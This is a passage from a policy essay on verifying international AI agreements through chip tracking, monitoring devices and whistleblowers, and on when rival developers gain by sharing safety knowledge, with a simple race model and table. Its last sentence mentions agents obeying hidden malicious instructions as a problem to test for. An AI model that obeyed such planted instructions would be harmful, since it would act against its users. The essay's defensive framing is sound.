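Verification research has concentrated on computation, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips that are hard to hide and easy to count. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a three-step check. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer then hands over records of how the training produced that snapshot, and inspectors repeat parts of the calculation to verify the records. Finally, tracking chip sales ensures that the developer has no secret stock of chips.

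Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Because the layers are largely independent, a violator would have to defeat several at once. If each of the six independently had a 40% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch about 95% of violations. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it.

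With such tools, inspectors could eventually confirm how much computation a developer used and whether it ran an agreed test on a particular model before release, but not whether the test was good or whether anyone drew the right conclusion from it. In Gan's model, labs reduce the risk of catastrophe by giving safety research more of their computing power. An inspector could measure how many chips a lab assigns to work it labels "safety", but the calculations look much alike whether the research is brilliant, useless or actually aimed at making the model more capable. Somebody competent would have to read the research to tell the difference.

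The methods based on people come closest to judging quality. An engineer who tells inspectors that managers ignored a bad test result gives evidence about the managers' judgement that no chip could record. The engineer takes a far greater risk in reporting to a foreign rival than to a national regulator, which is another reason to leave the detailed checks to national regulators and audit those regulators.

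### Sharing safety knowledge instead

A developer that can't inspect its rival could try to make the rival safer by helping it. This requires no admission of weakness and no access to anyone's offices. Help also works on a rival that is sceptical of the risk, if it makes precautions cheap enough. In an earlier example, a sceptical developer skipped a precaution that cost 30 because it expected the precaution to save only 8. If a rival gave it a ready-made tool that reduced the cost to 7, it would take the precaution without changing its mind about the risk.

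Rivals can cooperate more safely on some kinds of AI safety research than on others. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues consider whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets, help a rival catch up or give the rival an opening to do harm. They judge the most suitable areas to be research on verification methods and shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for handling an incident or organising a test. Joint work on tests is riskier, because a good test for dangerous abilities reveals how to bring those abilities out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told EconoTimes that the American and Chinese governments might begin with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details. By these standards, sharing Bessent's "best practices" would be fairly safe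 if officials compared how they decide when a model is ready for release, but less safe if they swapped test questions.

One objection is that safety knowledge can speed up the rival, as it has before. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, partly to make AI do what people want. The technique also made chatbots useful enough to sell and helped start the commercial race. A method that lets developers trust their agents with longer tasks would probably have a similar effect.

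Tan's model of a race gives a rough idea of when helping a rival is worthwhile. Suppose deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each developer 100, and each is equally likely to go first. One developer's system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 72%. If the safer developer shares knowledge that raises its rival's chance to 80%, its own expected loss from catastrophe falls by 4. But the knowledge may also make the rival faster. The table shows how far the rival's 50% chance of going first could rise before sharing left the safer developer worse off.

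| Value of the prize | Largest rise worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 20 | Any rise, even to 100% |
| 50 | About 13 percentage points |
| 100 | About 6 percentage points |

If the prize is small, a developer does better to lose to a safe rival than to risk an unsafe one winning, but if it is large, even a modest boost to the rival's speed outweighs the gain in safety. Sharing also depends on risk estimates, so with a prize of 50, a developer that puts all these risks ten times lower would share only what raised the rival's chance of winning by about 1 percentage point or less. The worried side will therefore want to share more than the sceptical side, and may get little in return.

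Sharing knowledge with a rival also doesn't ensure that the rival uses it, as with the American nuclear locks of the 1960s. With AI, the giver can sometimes check. If it shares a defence against hidden malicious instructions, it can test whether agents running on the rival's next public model still obey such instructions.
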